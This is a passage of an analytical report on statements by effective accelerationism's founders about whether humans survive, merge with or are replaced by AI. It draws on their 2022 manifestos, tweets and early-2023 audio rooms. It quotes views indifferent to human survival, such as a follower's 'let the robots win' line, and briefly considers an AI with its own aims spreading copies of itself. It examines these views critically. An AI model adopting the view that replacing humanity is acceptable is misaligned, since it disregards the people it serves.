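# What the founders of effective accelerationism have said about human survival and replacement by AI

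## Who the founders are and what "human survival" can mean

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement whose members want technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), to advance as fast as possible. A few pseudonymous posters started it on Twitter in late May 2022. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has given much attention to the dangers of AI. Well-known investors later adopted the label, including Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator.

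The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), who want AI to advance without limit, have talked since 2022 about what will happen to humans when machines overtake them. They spoke at first to a few people late at night and later to large podcast audiences. Their statements have varied a good deal, but it is harder to tell whether their position has changed, partly because "human survival" can mean several things.

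### The early posters

The best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked at Google before founding the computing company Extropic. Forbes reported in December 2023 that he ran the Beff Jezos account. Verdon's closest partner kept the pseudonym bayeslord. Upstream's podcast episode *E45* (2024), recorded after Verdon had lost his anonymity, introduced bayeslord as an e/acc founder under that name alone.

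Two more people took part in the naming. *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, reproduces the exchange. A user named jayden announced that he had "just invented a new philosophy with the boys" and tagged Beff Jezos, bayeslord and @zestular. The owner of @zestular replied with the name on 31 May 2022. The account's display name was "swarthy", and on the same day Swarthy published the first written definition of e/acc on Substack. Beff Jezos later credited the name to "Zesty". Given the handle, Swarthy and Zesty are very likely the same person.

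Much of the early talk took place in Twitter Spaces, live audio rooms that any user can join. *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* is a rough transcript of a 2023 Space in which the founders described those early days to Andreessen (pmarca on Twitter) and Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit. Bayeslord said the two founders used to talk at three or four in the morning with five, ten or perhaps twenty people listening. Beff Jezos added that they bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety researchers. They then put what bayeslord called a joke label on beliefs that many people in technology already held, and the label spread.

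In that room, bayeslord explained that the founders were busy and didn't want to write 50,000-word rebuttals, so they published bare principles and let sympathetic readers fill in the rest. This kept e/acc hard for outsiders to understand and gave critics little to attack, an effect bayeslord called unintentional. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that Beff Jezos has admitted the announcement tweet of May 2022 was something of a "shitpost". So when an early e/acc text leaves something out, the founders may or may not have had a view on it, and an apparent joke may or may not be serious.

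### Nick Land and the extropians

The founders drew on two older bodies of thought, and these give very different parts to human beings.

Nick Land is an English philosopher who led a research group at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. According to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, the academic Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism" for Land's vision in 2008. Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) explains the idea by contrasting capitalism with a thermostat, which keeps a room's temperature steady by correcting every drift. Under capitalism, Land argues, commerce and industry stimulate each other in a circuit that runs faster and needs less from outside as it closes. He sees no purpose for the circuit beyond itself, and he calls mankind "its temporary host, not its master". According to Palladium's *Make Yourself Human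 Again* (2023), Land considers capitalism to be already an artificial intelligence, which for now runs on human hardware. Land had written that "nothing human makes it out of the near future" as early as 1994.

The founders' writing draws clearly on Land. Swarthy's founding post repeats whole lines of Land's 2017 essay, including the one that defines accelerationism as the self-awareness of capitalism. Beff Jezos and bayeslord also name Land in a footnote to their manifesto of July 2022, where they treat capitalism as a form of intelligence. It is less clear what they made of Land's idea that capital will one day no longer need its human host. In the 2023 audio room, Masad said that on Land's view the machine of technology and markets, which the founders call technocapital, might work for its own benefit rather than humanity's. Andreessen added that people would then be its slaves. Both agreed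 that e/acc differs from earlier accelerationism because it takes the machine to be good. The conversation then moved on to who should control AI, and neither founder said for whom the machine was good. In *merchants of death*, an article for Mother Jones, Breland reports that current proponents keep their distance from Land.

Extropianism is the more optimistic of e/acc's two ancestors. It grew up in the 1990s around a mailing list whose members argued about topics such as nanotechnology, mind uploading and the settlement of space. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), a Turing Church newsletter post by Giulio Prisco, who has called himself an extropian since those years, describes it as a wildly optimistic philosophy of human empowerment through science. Prisco finds the same spirit in e/acc. *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, a December 2023 Truthdig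 article by Émile Torres, a critic of e/acc, also treats the movement as in many ways an update of extropianism with AI at its centre. Extropians shared e/acc's free-market politics and held that anyone weighing a new technology must count the harm of not building it. Verdon's choice of "Extropic" as a company name also suggests a link. The newsletter Ecstatic Integration calls Land's accelerationism a nihilist version of extropianism. Both traditions look forward to minds beyond the human, but only the extropians, at least in Prisco's description, begin from what humans stand to gain.

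### Transhumanism and posthumanism

Extropians were transhumanists who wanted to use technology to enhance human beings. Beff Jezos, by contrast, tweeted on 31 May 2022, the day e/acc was named, that the founders' conversation had "focused on post-humanist angles". In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the July 2022 manifesto, he counts himself among the movement's posthumanists, by which he means that intelligence should move beyond the human form. The manifesto also distinguishes e/acc from transhumanism because e/acc has no loyalty to the biological substrate, meaning the brain cells that minds run on.

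Torres objects that this doesn't distinguish e/acc from transhumanism, since most transhumanists have no loyalty to a biological substrate either. Torres quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who has written that preserving humanity forever as it is now might squander its potential. Torres is right about substrate, because a transhumanist can look forward to a silicon body as eagerly as anyone in e/acc.

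The remaining difference between transhumanism and posthumanism is whether the new minds descend from people. A transhumanist, as defined here, wants silicon bodies for people or for what people turn themselves into, while a posthumanist in the founders' sense can be content with a mind that was never a person and has no person's memories. The manifesto does not settle which of these Beff Jezos had in mind, because its word for the move to new substrates, "transduced", could describe either uploading a living brain or building a new mind from scratch. He also did not keep the labels apart for long. In the 2023 audio room he spoke of his own "posthumanist/transhumanist bent". The label a founder uses is therefore weak evidence of what he thinks should happen to people.

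### Three meanings of survival

A promise that humanity will survive may mean personal survival, in which AI does not kill the people now alive. It may instead mean species survival, in which human beings of some sort still exist in a thousand years. Or it may mean legacy survival, in which something humans made carries on, such as machine minds or a civilisation that began on Earth.

One of these kinds of survival can happen without the others. If everyone alive today dies peacefully in old age and nobody has children, people have survived in the personal sense, but the species ends. If a war spares only ten thousand people, the species survives but almost everyone dies. If machines kill every human being and then fill the galaxy with science and conversation, only humanity's legacy survives.

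Torres quotes Verdon as writing that e/acc aims to "minimize existential risk to life itself, as a whole", and reports that, for Verdon, future life may be entirely technological. Together, these statements commit Verdon only to legacy survival and leave personal and species survival open. He could meet that commitment whether humans died out or eight billion people and their descendants flourished, so the quoted sentence does not prove that he wants anyone gone.

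Swarthy's founding post has the same gap. Its first point is that humanity's overarching goal is "to preserve the light of consciousness", a phrase the post takes from a tweet by Elon Musk about settling other planets. A conscious machine would count as part of what humanity has to preserve.

Other e/acc writing is more definite. Torres also quotes a passage in which Verdon and his colleagues want interstellar transport "so that humanity can spread beyond the Earth". Unless "humanity" includes machines, this is a hope for the human species. The founders wrote both kinds of sentence, and reading only one kind gives a misleadingly simple picture of their views.

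The ambiguity did not start with e/acc. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, an influential writer on existential risk, counts the replacement of biological intelligence by machines that lack consciousness as one possible catastrophe. Torres takes this to imply that replacement by conscious machines would be fine. So even people who work on the dangers of AI do not always use "existential risk" to mean a risk to humans.

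### Five questions

To compare statements made years apart, in tweets, manifestos and three-hour interviews, it helps to ask the same things of each:

1. What does the speaker predict?
2. Does the speaker value humans for their own sake?
3. Does the speaker expect replacement, merger or coexistence?
4. Does the speaker want that future hastened?
5. How likely does the speaker think it is that AI will kill people now alive?

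Replacement here means that AI takes over the role of humans, who no longer exist or no longer affect events. In a merger, humans join themselves to AI through anything from wearable devices to brain implants or uploaded minds. Coexistence means that humans, enhanced or not, live alongside independent AI. These categories can overlap. A merger in which the human part shrinks to nothing looks much like replacement, so the details a speaker gives matter more than the term they use.

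Whether someone predicts that machines will outgrow humans and whether they approve need to be asked separately, because Land, for one, refuses to connect the two. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Lê told Land that academics keep asking him "but are you for this?" and that he dismisses the question as beside the point. Land answered, "Totally." Palladium considers him less neutral and describes him as shrugging at the end of human control or cheering it on. Critics of e/acc often infer approval from a prediction alone. They sometimes have good grounds for thinking the speaker approves, but those grounds have to come from something else the speaker said.

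Wanting to speed up AI also does not imply any particular estimate of its danger. Palladium describes a type of researcher at the big AI laboratories who thinks the work will probably kill everyone but speeds it up anyway, hoping to learn how to control AI on the way. Torres quotes Verdon, by contrast, as putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from human-level AI at "zero or near zero". That answers the question of whether AI will kill people only if the catastrophe he has in mind is the death of people. If he means the end of "life itself, as a whole", he might not count a future in which machines had succeeded humanity as a catastrophe, and the estimate would have little bearing on whether people now living survive.

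Whether a speaker values humans for their own sake is the hardest of the five questions to answer from a text. The New Atlantis reports that Beff Jezos and bayeslord repeatedly said they support efforts to align AI with human welfare, and that bayeslord called "reliability engineering" valuable work. This is some evidence that they value humans, since people indifferent to human welfare would have little reason to keep bringing it up. But an engineer can also want a reliable machine because unreliable ones do not sell. We cannot tell from either remark what the founders would choose if human welfare and the growth of intelligence conflicted.

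### Two futures with equal growth

Imagine two futures with the same economic growth, the same energy use and the same amount of intelligence, equally conscious, but with humans in only one of them. Does the statement being examined give any reason to prefer the future with humans?

Prisco's "human empowerment" gives a reason for humans to survive, because people must exist to be empowered. So does the hope that humanity will spread beyond the Earth. Land's idea of self-feeding capital gives no such reason, because humans add nothing once the process can run without them. The aim of protecting life as a whole gives none either, provided machines count as alive. Torres describes Verdon's goal as climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. A machine civilisation would rank as high on that scale as a human one that used the same amount of energy.

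The July 2022 manifesto values variety on the grounds that a varied population adapts faster. Someone could argue for keeping humans on that basis, since they are one more kind of mind and the system does better with many kinds. This could be mistaken for concern for humans themselves, but it values them for what they contribute. The argument therefore fails the test, which stipulates that the future without humans is just as intelligent and grows just as fast.

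A tie does not imply hostility, though. A tweet about chip supply will fail the test because it is about chips. Failure is informative when a text is meant to say what matters in the long run, as a manifesto is, and still gives no reason to want people in that future.

### Shift or restatement

In this report, a shift is a changed answer to one of the five questions. A restatement gives the same answers in different words or with different emphasis. If a founder expected in 2022 that machines would replace humans, and in 2024 that humans would merge with them, that is a shift. If he always meant uploaded people when he wrote about moving consciousness to new substrates, then talk of merger two years later is a restatement in friendlier language.

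The comparison has to be between statements by the same person, because Swarthy, bayeslord and Beff Jezos were separate posters who shared a label, and the manifesto attributes posthumanism only to "parts of e/acc". It also has to allow for questions that nobody had answered before. If a founder never said in 2022 whether he valued humans for their own sake, and later says in an interview that he does, he has added to his stated views but may not have changed his mind. That depends on what he believed before the interview, and the early texts give only hints about it.

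## The manifestos of 2022

The founders of e/acc set out their ideas in three short texts. Swarthy published a definition on 31 May 2022, and Beff Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (the Notes) on 10 July. Several members of the group wrote "What the F* is e/acc?" together, and it most likely appeared later that year. All three texts mention people, but usually in passing while making a point about technology or physics, so the founders' early view of human survival has to be inferred from these remarks.

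### Swarthy's list

Swarthy's post, most of which Know Your Meme reproduces, is a numbered list interspersed with tweets. It opens with the goal of preserving the light of consciousness, then turns to technocapital, which Swarthy says is growing in power and can't be stopped.

To support this, Swarthy included a tweet that bayeslord had posted the day before. "The train isn't slowing down," bayeslord wrote, arguing that people have no choice because nobody can redesign the economy to keep AI out or "melt the GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Bayeslord did not promise that things would go well for people, and opened the tweet by admitting to being "a bit apprehensive about all of this". So a co-founder of a movement famous for its optimism was uneasy the day before its founding.

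Swarthy also saw a risk of extinction. The sixth point is that technology is leverage, and that progress makes it easier to "extinguish all conscious life in our corner of the universe". Many people who want to slow AI down would agree, but Swarthy disagrees with them about the remedy and adds that attempts to stall progress carry their own risks. The sentence about extinction does not name AI as the likely cause, and an engineered disease would fit it equally well. Still, Swarthy's position is far from the "zero or near zero" chance that Verdon has given for an existential catastrophe from human-level AI.

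Swarthy's most emphatic statement about humans is the ninth point, typed in capitals, that they have agency right now and can affect how the turning point arrives. This seems to conflict with the claim that nothing can stop technocapital, but both can be true if people can steer the process early on without being able to halt it. The eighth point supports this reading, since Swarthy writes there that whoever first controls the "hyper-parameters" of AI and technocapital will have immense power over the future of consciousness. Hyper-parameters are the settings an engineer chooses before training a model. The words "right now" suggest that people's chance to steer will pass. Swarthy does not explain who or what will hold the controls afterwards.

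The last point defines e/acc as a set of ideas and practices for raising the likelihood of a "technocapital singularity" and, after it, "the ability for emergent consciousness to flourish". In this kind of writing, a singularity is a point at which technology improves itself so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. "Emergent consciousness" might include the minds of future people, but it more naturally means minds that arise from the process.

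The description of technocapital as creating "unthinkable next-generation lifeforms", which later reached a much larger audience, probably also comes from Swarthy's post. *Effective accelerationism*, an online encyclopedia entry, credits the phrase to a New York Times article that Kevin Roose published on 10 December 2023, but Roose was quoting an older source. The phrase is not in the Notes, and it matches the vocabulary of Swarthy's post, in which technocapital produces new consciousness. It points away from merger, because a lifeform that technocapital creates is a new being, and a person who has moved into a computer hardly fits that description. It leaves open whether people would still exist alongside these lifeforms.

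### The physics in the Notes

Beff Jezos had a different emphasis from the start. On the day Swarthy's post came out, he tweeted that a "fractal optimization algorithm" had created life, intelligence and every larger organisation we know, and that e/acc aimed to expand its scope and scale. Six weeks later, he and bayeslord developed that idea in the Notes, which they describe as "quickly put together point-form notes" based on public and private conversations. They published them in a newsletter advertised as containing "schizo thoughts" about e/acc. Some of the wording may be careless, but the argument has a clear order.

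The argument depends on two terms from physics. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work, such as the energy in petrol, unlike heat that has already spread out. Dissipative adaptation is the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter continually driven by an outside energy source tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy and giving it off as heat. emptywheel's *Techbro Theories Of Everything* gives the example of a plant, which takes in concentrated sunlight, uses it to build sugars and gives off far less concentrated infrared light. The plant keeps itself orderly while entropy, or disorder, rises in the universe as a whole.

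Beff Jezos and bayeslord turn this into a general law. They write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted itself to capture more free energy and convert it to more entropy. In their account, living things copy themselves because more copies use more energy, and evolution is a special case of the law. Intelligence is the same kind of adaptation on a shorter timescale, because a creature that can spot patterns finds new resources within its own lifetime. They say consciousness arises when intelligence passes a certain threshold, much as water freezes at a certain temperature.

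The founders also describe states, companies and other groups as "meta-organisms" made up of many agents, and civilisation as a meta-organism made up of these groups. They argue that under capitalism, companies and other groups compete, and resources tend to flow to the ones that are useful to civilisation. In their view, capitalism therefore finds and uses energy as an intelligent creature does, so they count it as a form of intelligence.

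They then conclude that e/acc should follow the "will of the universe" and help to bring about larger and smarter civilisations. They argue that most free energy lies beyond our solar system, so a civilisation that wants to keep growing must travel to it. To spread that far, intelligence will have to move to non-biological substrates. They see working directly on the technology for this move as one of the best ways to speed up the growth of civilisation.

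The first step is already shaky. The founders derive their law from results by the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks, and the word "exponentially" has a real basis there. Crooks compared a process with the same process run backwards. If the forward process produces an amount of entropy ΔS, then

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k),

where k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces entropy of 10k is about 22,000 times likelier to run forwards than backwards. This explains why eggs break and do not reassemble. But the equation compares a process with its own reversal. It does not rank one possible future against another, which is what the founders need, and a future with a galactic civilisation is not the reverse of a future without one. England's hypothesis is an attempt to get from the equation to something closer to their claim, and it remains a hypothesis.

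In Truthdig, Torres complains that Verdon writes as if England's speculative theory were established science, and points out that England does not extend it to economics. emptywheel leaves open whether England even thinks the process underlies all of evolution.

The wording also changes halfway through, and the change matters more for people than the physics does. At first, the founders say the universe favours matter that converts free energy to entropy. When they later describe the aims of e/acc, civilisations convert free energy to "utility at grander and grander scales". Entropy is a physical quantity that a forest fire produces in large amounts, but utility means usefulness, and a thing has to be useful to someone. The founders could have named human beings as the ones who benefit. Where they do name a beneficiary, it is civilisation as a whole, and they do not specify who has to be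 in it.

Even if the physics were sound, it would not follow that anyone should help the process along. Torres objects that Verdon commits an elementary fallacy by treating what is the case as what ought to be the case. Iron releases free energy when it rusts, but nobody concludes that we should let bridges corrode. The founders reply that resistance is futile. Swarthy and bayeslord both insisted that nobody could stop the process, and Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* quotes the line "going back is not an option" from an e/acc manifesto. But if resistance were hopeless, people would have a reason to save their effort, not a reason to think the outcome good. A process that nobody can stop would also hardly need a movement behind it. And resistance may not be hopeless on the timescales people care about, since a coat of paint can keep a bridge standing for decades. The founders could instead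 say that they simply value the growth of life and intelligence, but they would then have to persuade people who value something else.

### Competition, control and the human share

Much of the Notes is about economics. The founders defend free competition with a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, who showed that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Suppose that half a population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves three, for an average of two. In the next generation the more fertile type makes up three quarters of the population, and the average rises to 2.5. If everyone had left two offspring, the average would have stayed at two. Beff Jezos and bayeslord conclude that a society should protect its variety, and the case for keeping humans as one more kind of mind depends on this theorem.

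Fisher's arithmetic offers humans little security, though. The average rose because the less fertile type fell from half of the population to a quarter. After ten generations it would make up about one member in 59,000. If machines prove fitter than humans in the founders' sense, the average improves because the human share shrinks. The number of humans need not fall. In this example the less fertile type replaces itself exactly, so its numbers stay constant while it becomes a tiny minority of an enormous population. Humans could therefore coexist with machines under this kind of selection, but it would be an accident if human numbers held steady, and the theorem sets no limit on how far they could fall.

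The founders argue that central planners rely on simple models of how people will react to a new rule, and that society is too chaotic for such models. Even total surveillance would not help, they say, because planners would still need models that a human being can understand, and these are "doomed to failure". They would rather let the system adapt by itself. They direct this argument at regulators and the opponents of AI within effective altruism, but it has consequences they do not discuss. The same reasoning applies to any deliberate human attempt to steer, and if human understanding is the limiting factor, humans will have less and less to decide as the system outgrows them. Readers who would call it replacement if humans survived but no longer affected events should find this passage more worrying than the better-known line about biology.

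A defender could answer that a market consists of people making choices, and that taking power from planners gives more of it to everyone else. A footnote in the Notes supports this reading. The founders say they are excited by network states, an idea from the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, and picture an archipelago of communities with different rules that compete for members and capital. People who can choose their community still have some say in how they live. This defence works as long as the members are people and their choices affect the market. The founders do not consider what happens when machines make better choices and own more of the capital.

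### What the founders wrote about humans

A few lines near the end of the Notes come up repeatedly in later arguments about Beff Jezos. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accused its author of being incurious and offered these lines as Beff's own account of his views.

The manifestos of 2022 include the statement that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". This expresses indifference, which is weaker than hostility. People who are indifferent to the survival of biological life don't want it to end, but they will not do much to save it either. Critics who worry about e/acc mostly worry about what its members would let happen.

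The founders apply the posthumanist label to only some of the movement, writing that "Parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff) consider ourselves post-humanists". The word "ourselves" suggests that Beff Jezos wrote the line. He certainly accepted the label, since his newsletter biography, reproduced in Reletter's *Beff’s Newsletter*, includes the words "cosmic post-humanist". The sentence does not commit bayeslord to the label, let alone Swarthy or the people who later put e/acc in their Twitter profiles. In its second half, however, the founders state, without limiting the claim to anyone, that consciousness and intelligence "will have to be" moved to non-biological substrates to reach the stars.

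The rest of the text does not settle whether people would make this move or machines would succeed them. The founders later write that "we should seek to acquire substrate-independence". People would have to still exist to acquire it, so this sounds like a plan for human minds to leave their bodies. Prisco took it that way in Turing Church. He largely agreed that "we'll have to move to new physical substrates" eventually, but added that human beings still needed to expand into the solar system this century to keep the spirit alive. He read the Notes as describing a very long journey that humans themselves will make.

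The passage on evolution points the other way. The founders argue that our intelligence would never have emerged if every species in our family tree had been afraid of "evolutionary forks from itself". A fork is a new branch. The species on the old branch do not become the new one, and they can live alongside it or be replaced by it. Chimpanzees and humans descend from a common ancestor and both are alive today, but the ancestor is gone, and the Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread into Europe. The founders tell the story from the winners' side. We are glad that our ancestors did not prevent us, but a Neanderthal with foresight would have had good reason to be afraid. When the fork is AI, living readers are in the Neanderthal's position, but the founders invite them to identify with the descendants.

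The founders' remarks on transhumanism are milder than they look when quoted. The founders reject "focusing strictly on transhumanism as the only moral path forward", which they call an "awfully anthropocentric" view of intelligence, but they leave room for enhancing human beings as one path among several. Someone who wants both brain implants for people and independent machine minds could agree with them.

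They go on to predict that we will one day look back on such human-centred views as we now look back on geocentrism, the old belief that the Sun and planets circle the Earth. Verdon later repeated the comparison to Lex Fridman's much larger audience. It works better against the belief that only humans can be intelligent than against a preference for the survival of one's children. Astronomers corrected geocentrism by observation, and the belief about intelligence could turn out to be a similar factual mistake, but observation cannot refute a preference. Rejecting geocentrism also did the Earth no harm. Taken literally, the comparison implies that humans will lose their special status but survive, since "we" will still be there to look back.

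The founders write that staying "perpetually anchored" to the human form is counter-productive "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". People without that goal have no reason to share the objection. The founders' argument against stasis is easier to accept. They say that holding humanity and civilisation in their current state is a recipe for catastrophic failure and would sacrifice huge benefits. Most people who want humans to survive would also like them to cure diseases and leave Earth before the Sun burns out. This is the most human-friendly passage in the Notes, because the failure the founders warn of would presumably be a failure for humanity too.

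### Zombies

In the Notes, Beff Jezos and bayeslord give one reassurance about the distant future, which is that we need not worry about AI filling the galaxy with brilliant machines that feel nothing. They say that "zombies", the philosophers' term for beings that behave just like conscious ones but have no inner experience, would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" to conscious minds.

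They give very little argument for this. Earlier in the text they posit that consciousness appears in any intelligence of sufficient scale. If so, highly intelligent zombies cannot exist, and there would be none to lose the competition. Otherwise, the founders need another reason to think that feeling helps a machine gather energy. Experience might instead use energy without improving performance, in which case selection would favour the zombies.

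The zombie claim still matters, because if the universe favoured zombies, the founders would have to choose between following it and preserving consciousness. The Notes tell readers to follow the will of the universe. But Torres quotes Verdon and a colleague as calling the loss of consciousness in the universe "the absolute worst outcome", and Swarthy's list starts from the goal of preserving it. The claim also shows that the founders cared enough about consciousness to need an assurance that nature favoured it, so they did not simply value whatever nature favours.

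In the 2022 manifestos, the founders offer no assurance that humans will survive. They never suggest that humans will have an advantage over machines, or that smarter civilisations will tend to look after the people who built them. They forecast only that natural selection will favour higher forms of intelligence, because these help a company or a state to find and exploit resources. In July 2022 they included a line to reassure readers who worried that the future would have no consciousness in it, but they answered the worry that it would have no people in it with a comparison to geocentrism.

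### "What the F* is e/acc?"

The title takes up a question that several users posted when Beff Jezos first announced the movement, according to The New Atlantis. The text probably came after the Notes, which do not mention it even though they end by recommending Swarthy's original post and some recent ones by bayeslord. Torres quotes the text and attributes it to Verdon and his e/acc colleagues.

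Its goals are very different in tone. The group wants to "increase human flourishing via pro-population growth policies and pro-economic growth policies", and to develop interstellar transport for humanity's sake. Swarthy's definition had also used the verb "flourish", but applied it to emergent consciousness rather than to people. The support for population growth suggests that the group did not expect humans to be gone within a generation.

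Santiago Cortés quotes a manifesto without naming it, very likely the same text. In her summary, the manifesto proposes responding to a world that evolves beyond our comprehension by building systems of stewardship, which would ensure the survival of human consciousness and of whatever other consciousness comes out of the expansion. This position is close to coexistence. The summary is her paraphrase rather than the founders' wording, but she mocks e/acc throughout the article and had no motive to make it sound kind.

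A human-friendly strand existed early, though not quite from the start. Swarthy's list has only traces of it, such as the insistence on human agency and the choice of a tweet about settling other planets, and the Notes have almost none. If "What the F* is e/acc?" dates from late 2022, as seems likely, the founders were writing about human flourishing a year before Forbes named Verdon, mostly for people on Twitter who already liked them, and did not invent the theme for podcast audiences.

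It is harder to tell why the founders wanted people to flourish. A larger, richer population uses more energy, so they may have valued population growth as a means of climbing the Kardashev scale, as Verdon wants to do. They could equally have wanted it for its own sake. They may also have had different periods in mind when they wrote the different texts, since having more humans in this century is compatible with machine minds in the distant future. A participant in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes e/acc people as looking forward to a "post-human" future of mostly machine intelligence, but also reports that they blame their opponents for standing in the way of longevity and prosperity, which are benefits for people.

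### What they left unanswered

The founders said plainly that they expected technology to keep accelerating and intelligence to outgrow biology, and that they wanted to speed up both. "Help unleash the beast, or get out of the way," Beff Jezos tweeted on 1 June 2022.

In the 2022 manifestos, the founders did not choose between replacement, merger and coexistence. The call to "acquire" substrate-independence suggests merger, the evolutionary forks suggest replacement or coexistence, and the references to population growth suggest that ordinary humans will survive for a long time. If a founder later spoke of merger, readers could therefore disagree about whether he had changed his mind.

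The manifestos also did not settle whether humans matter for their own sake. In the test of the two futures, Swarthy's list and the Notes give no reason to prefer the one with humans, because both futures preserve the light of consciousness and obey the will of the universe. "What the F* is e/acc?" gives a reason only if human flourishing is a goal in its own right, and not just a way to climb the Kardashev scale.

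Beff Jezos and bayeslord close the Notes with a list of "counter-points" to "AGI alarmists", whose main claim is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match humans at nearly everything, might kill everyone. None of the counter-points is that it won't. The founders argue instead that higher intelligence will win out, that it will be conscious, that attachment to the human form is parochial and that stagnation is worse. All of this could be true even if AI killed everyone now alive. In October 2022 the Twitter user @growing_daniel wrote that an e/acc follower at a meetup had explained the point of the movement to him: let the robots win, "murder us" and explore the galaxy without us. The follower or @growing_daniel may have been joking, but little in the Notes contradicts that account.

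## What the founders posted and said under pseudonyms, 2022 to November 2023

After the manifestos, the founders mostly spoke rather than wrote. By March 2023 bayeslord estimated that they had spent thousands of hours in Twitter Spaces. Three conversations from that month are documented in writing. On 3 March the founders spoke with Andreessen and Masad. On 11 March Moment of Zen, a technology podcast, released a debate on AI safety in which both founders took part. On 12 March they held a Space with the musician Grimes, which diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023) transcribes. Verdon was still anonymous that month, and Forbes did not name him for almost another nine months.

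The transcripts of the two Spaces were typed quickly and informally, so they are more reliable for what people meant than for their exact words. Some sentences break off, a few names are wrong, and in one place the speaker labelled Beff appears to address Beff.

Beff Jezos's tweets from 2022 are harder to check because they survive largely in other people's copies, which often omit the date and the message being answered. Verdon said in a February 2024 Space, which survives in a machine transcript (AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, 2024), that Twitter had locked him out of his original account shortly before Musk bought the company. He said Twitter had told him to log in and delete a tweet claiming that COVID came from a laboratory, but he couldn't get back in because he had signed up with something like a disposable email address. He said he had also lost his original Substack,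 where the first e/acc blog post had appeared. Know Your Meme credits the founding post to Swarthy, so Verdon may have hosted a text that Swarthy wrote, or he may have meant a different post.

### Andreessen's definition

According to *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Andreessen said in the Space of 3 March that he wasn't sure he counted as a full effective accelerationist, but he thought the world badly needed more technology and economic growth. He said fifty years of stagnation had meant "all the gains in human welfare not happening" and had turned politics into a zero-sum fight. "Is that e/acc?" he asked. "Nailed it," Beff Jezos replied. Masad added that growth creates more possibility "for the human race as a whole".

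This definition gives a reason to prefer a future with humans in it, since human welfare depends on humans existing. If Beff Jezos meant his answer literally, the human-centred language he used after the unmasking was not new. But two words of agreement with a famous guest are weak evidence. He didn't mention consciousness, the stars or new substrates, which he had put at the centre of the July 2022 manifesto. He agreed that e/acc aims to make people better off, but didn't say whether that was its main aim.

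A few minutes earlier, he had explained in his own words how e/acc began, and mentioned his "posthumanist/transhumanist bent". As a physicist he had brooded on the eventual heat death of the universe and become nihilistic, and he recovered by studying the forces that had produced life and intelligence. He wanted technology to speed up so that physics could advance again and civilisation could spread to other planets. He also wanted to spread "a viral ideology of positivity", because friends of his had become depressed about the future and he had heard of some killing themselves. There is no reason to doubt his concern, but it was for the morale of people now alive, and someone can feel that strongly without having a view on whether there should be people in a thousand years.

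Masad raised Land's worry about whom technocapital serves and added that "maybe it's not our place to tell it where it goes". It isn't clear whether he was still paraphrasing Land. Neither founder responded to the point, but Beff Jezos had just said that technocapital assigns money to useful things, and that if you find a way to add utility over the long term, "it will reward you". His example was Musk, who had worked out that civilisation would want rockets and electric cars.

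That is good news only for people who can be useful, and if machines become better than people at everything, there may be no such people. Beff Jezos did expect people to have a role in the near future. He predicted that companies would train models on their own private data and become superintelligences, in which each employee would work like one specialised model among many. This would be a kind of merger between the company and AI.

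Beff Jezos repeated the manifesto's case for variety, but this time he conceded that variety brings "more potential for downside, sure". An investor with a hundred companies can accept that trade because the worst any one of them can do is fail. The trade looks less attractive when the downside falls on the only human species. Jezos did not say what he thought the worst case was.

Bayeslord had a more specific idea of how people would stay safe. If a few laboratories kept very capable models to themselves while everyone else had weak ones, a criminal who built a strong model would gain a huge advantage. If the models spread widely, everyone's defences would improve together and the advantage would shrink. Bayeslord called this "alpha dissipation", from "alpha", the traders' word for an edge over the market. The argument is reasonable when applied to people who misuse AI, and its implicit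 premise is that ordinary people are worth defending. It is much weaker when applied to an AI with aims of its own, which might also gain from having copies everywhere.

Bayeslord also extended the manifesto's objection to planners, calling the idea of planning over thousands or millions of years "laughable". Someone who believes this can't consistently promise that humans will still exist in the distant future, though they can hope so.

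### Grimes and the Neanderthals

The Moment of Zen podcast episode *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, released on 11 March, came closer to the question of replacement. A nine-minute chapter at the two-hour mark is titled "Are we in the same position as neanderthals, before humans?" The manifesto had told readers not to fear evolutionary forks, and now either the founders or someone debating them had asked about the species that died out after one. The chapter title doesn't record the founders' answer, but it shows that they had faced the question well before Forbes named Verdon. If they later said little about it, that was not because they were unaware of it. An earlier chapter, just after one on transhumanism, is titled "Equanimity amidst the singularity", which could mean calm confidence that people will be fine or calm acceptance that they won't.

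Grimes had heard part of a recent podcast with the founders, very likely this one, and thought it excellent. She joined them on 12 March to complain that they sounded reasonable in conversation but frightening on Twitter. She said friends were coming to her in a panic, and people at parties felt they had to apologise before saying that somebody ought to understand how these machines work.

Grimes then came closer than anyone else in the two Spaces to asking the founders to choose between consciousness and people. She said that until she had children, she had thought it didn't matter if humans died, and that part of her still felt that "as long as there's consciousness that's fine". But she wanted to fight for humans, most of whom didn't know what was happening and had never consented to it. Bayeslord replied, "I agree," then spoke of a responsibility to build technology well and to consider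 the risks. Grimes had ended with a plea for consideration towards other people, and bayeslord may have been agreeing only with that. Still, bayeslord didn't say that consciousness was all that mattered, despite having a good opportunity to say it to a guest who had once felt that way.

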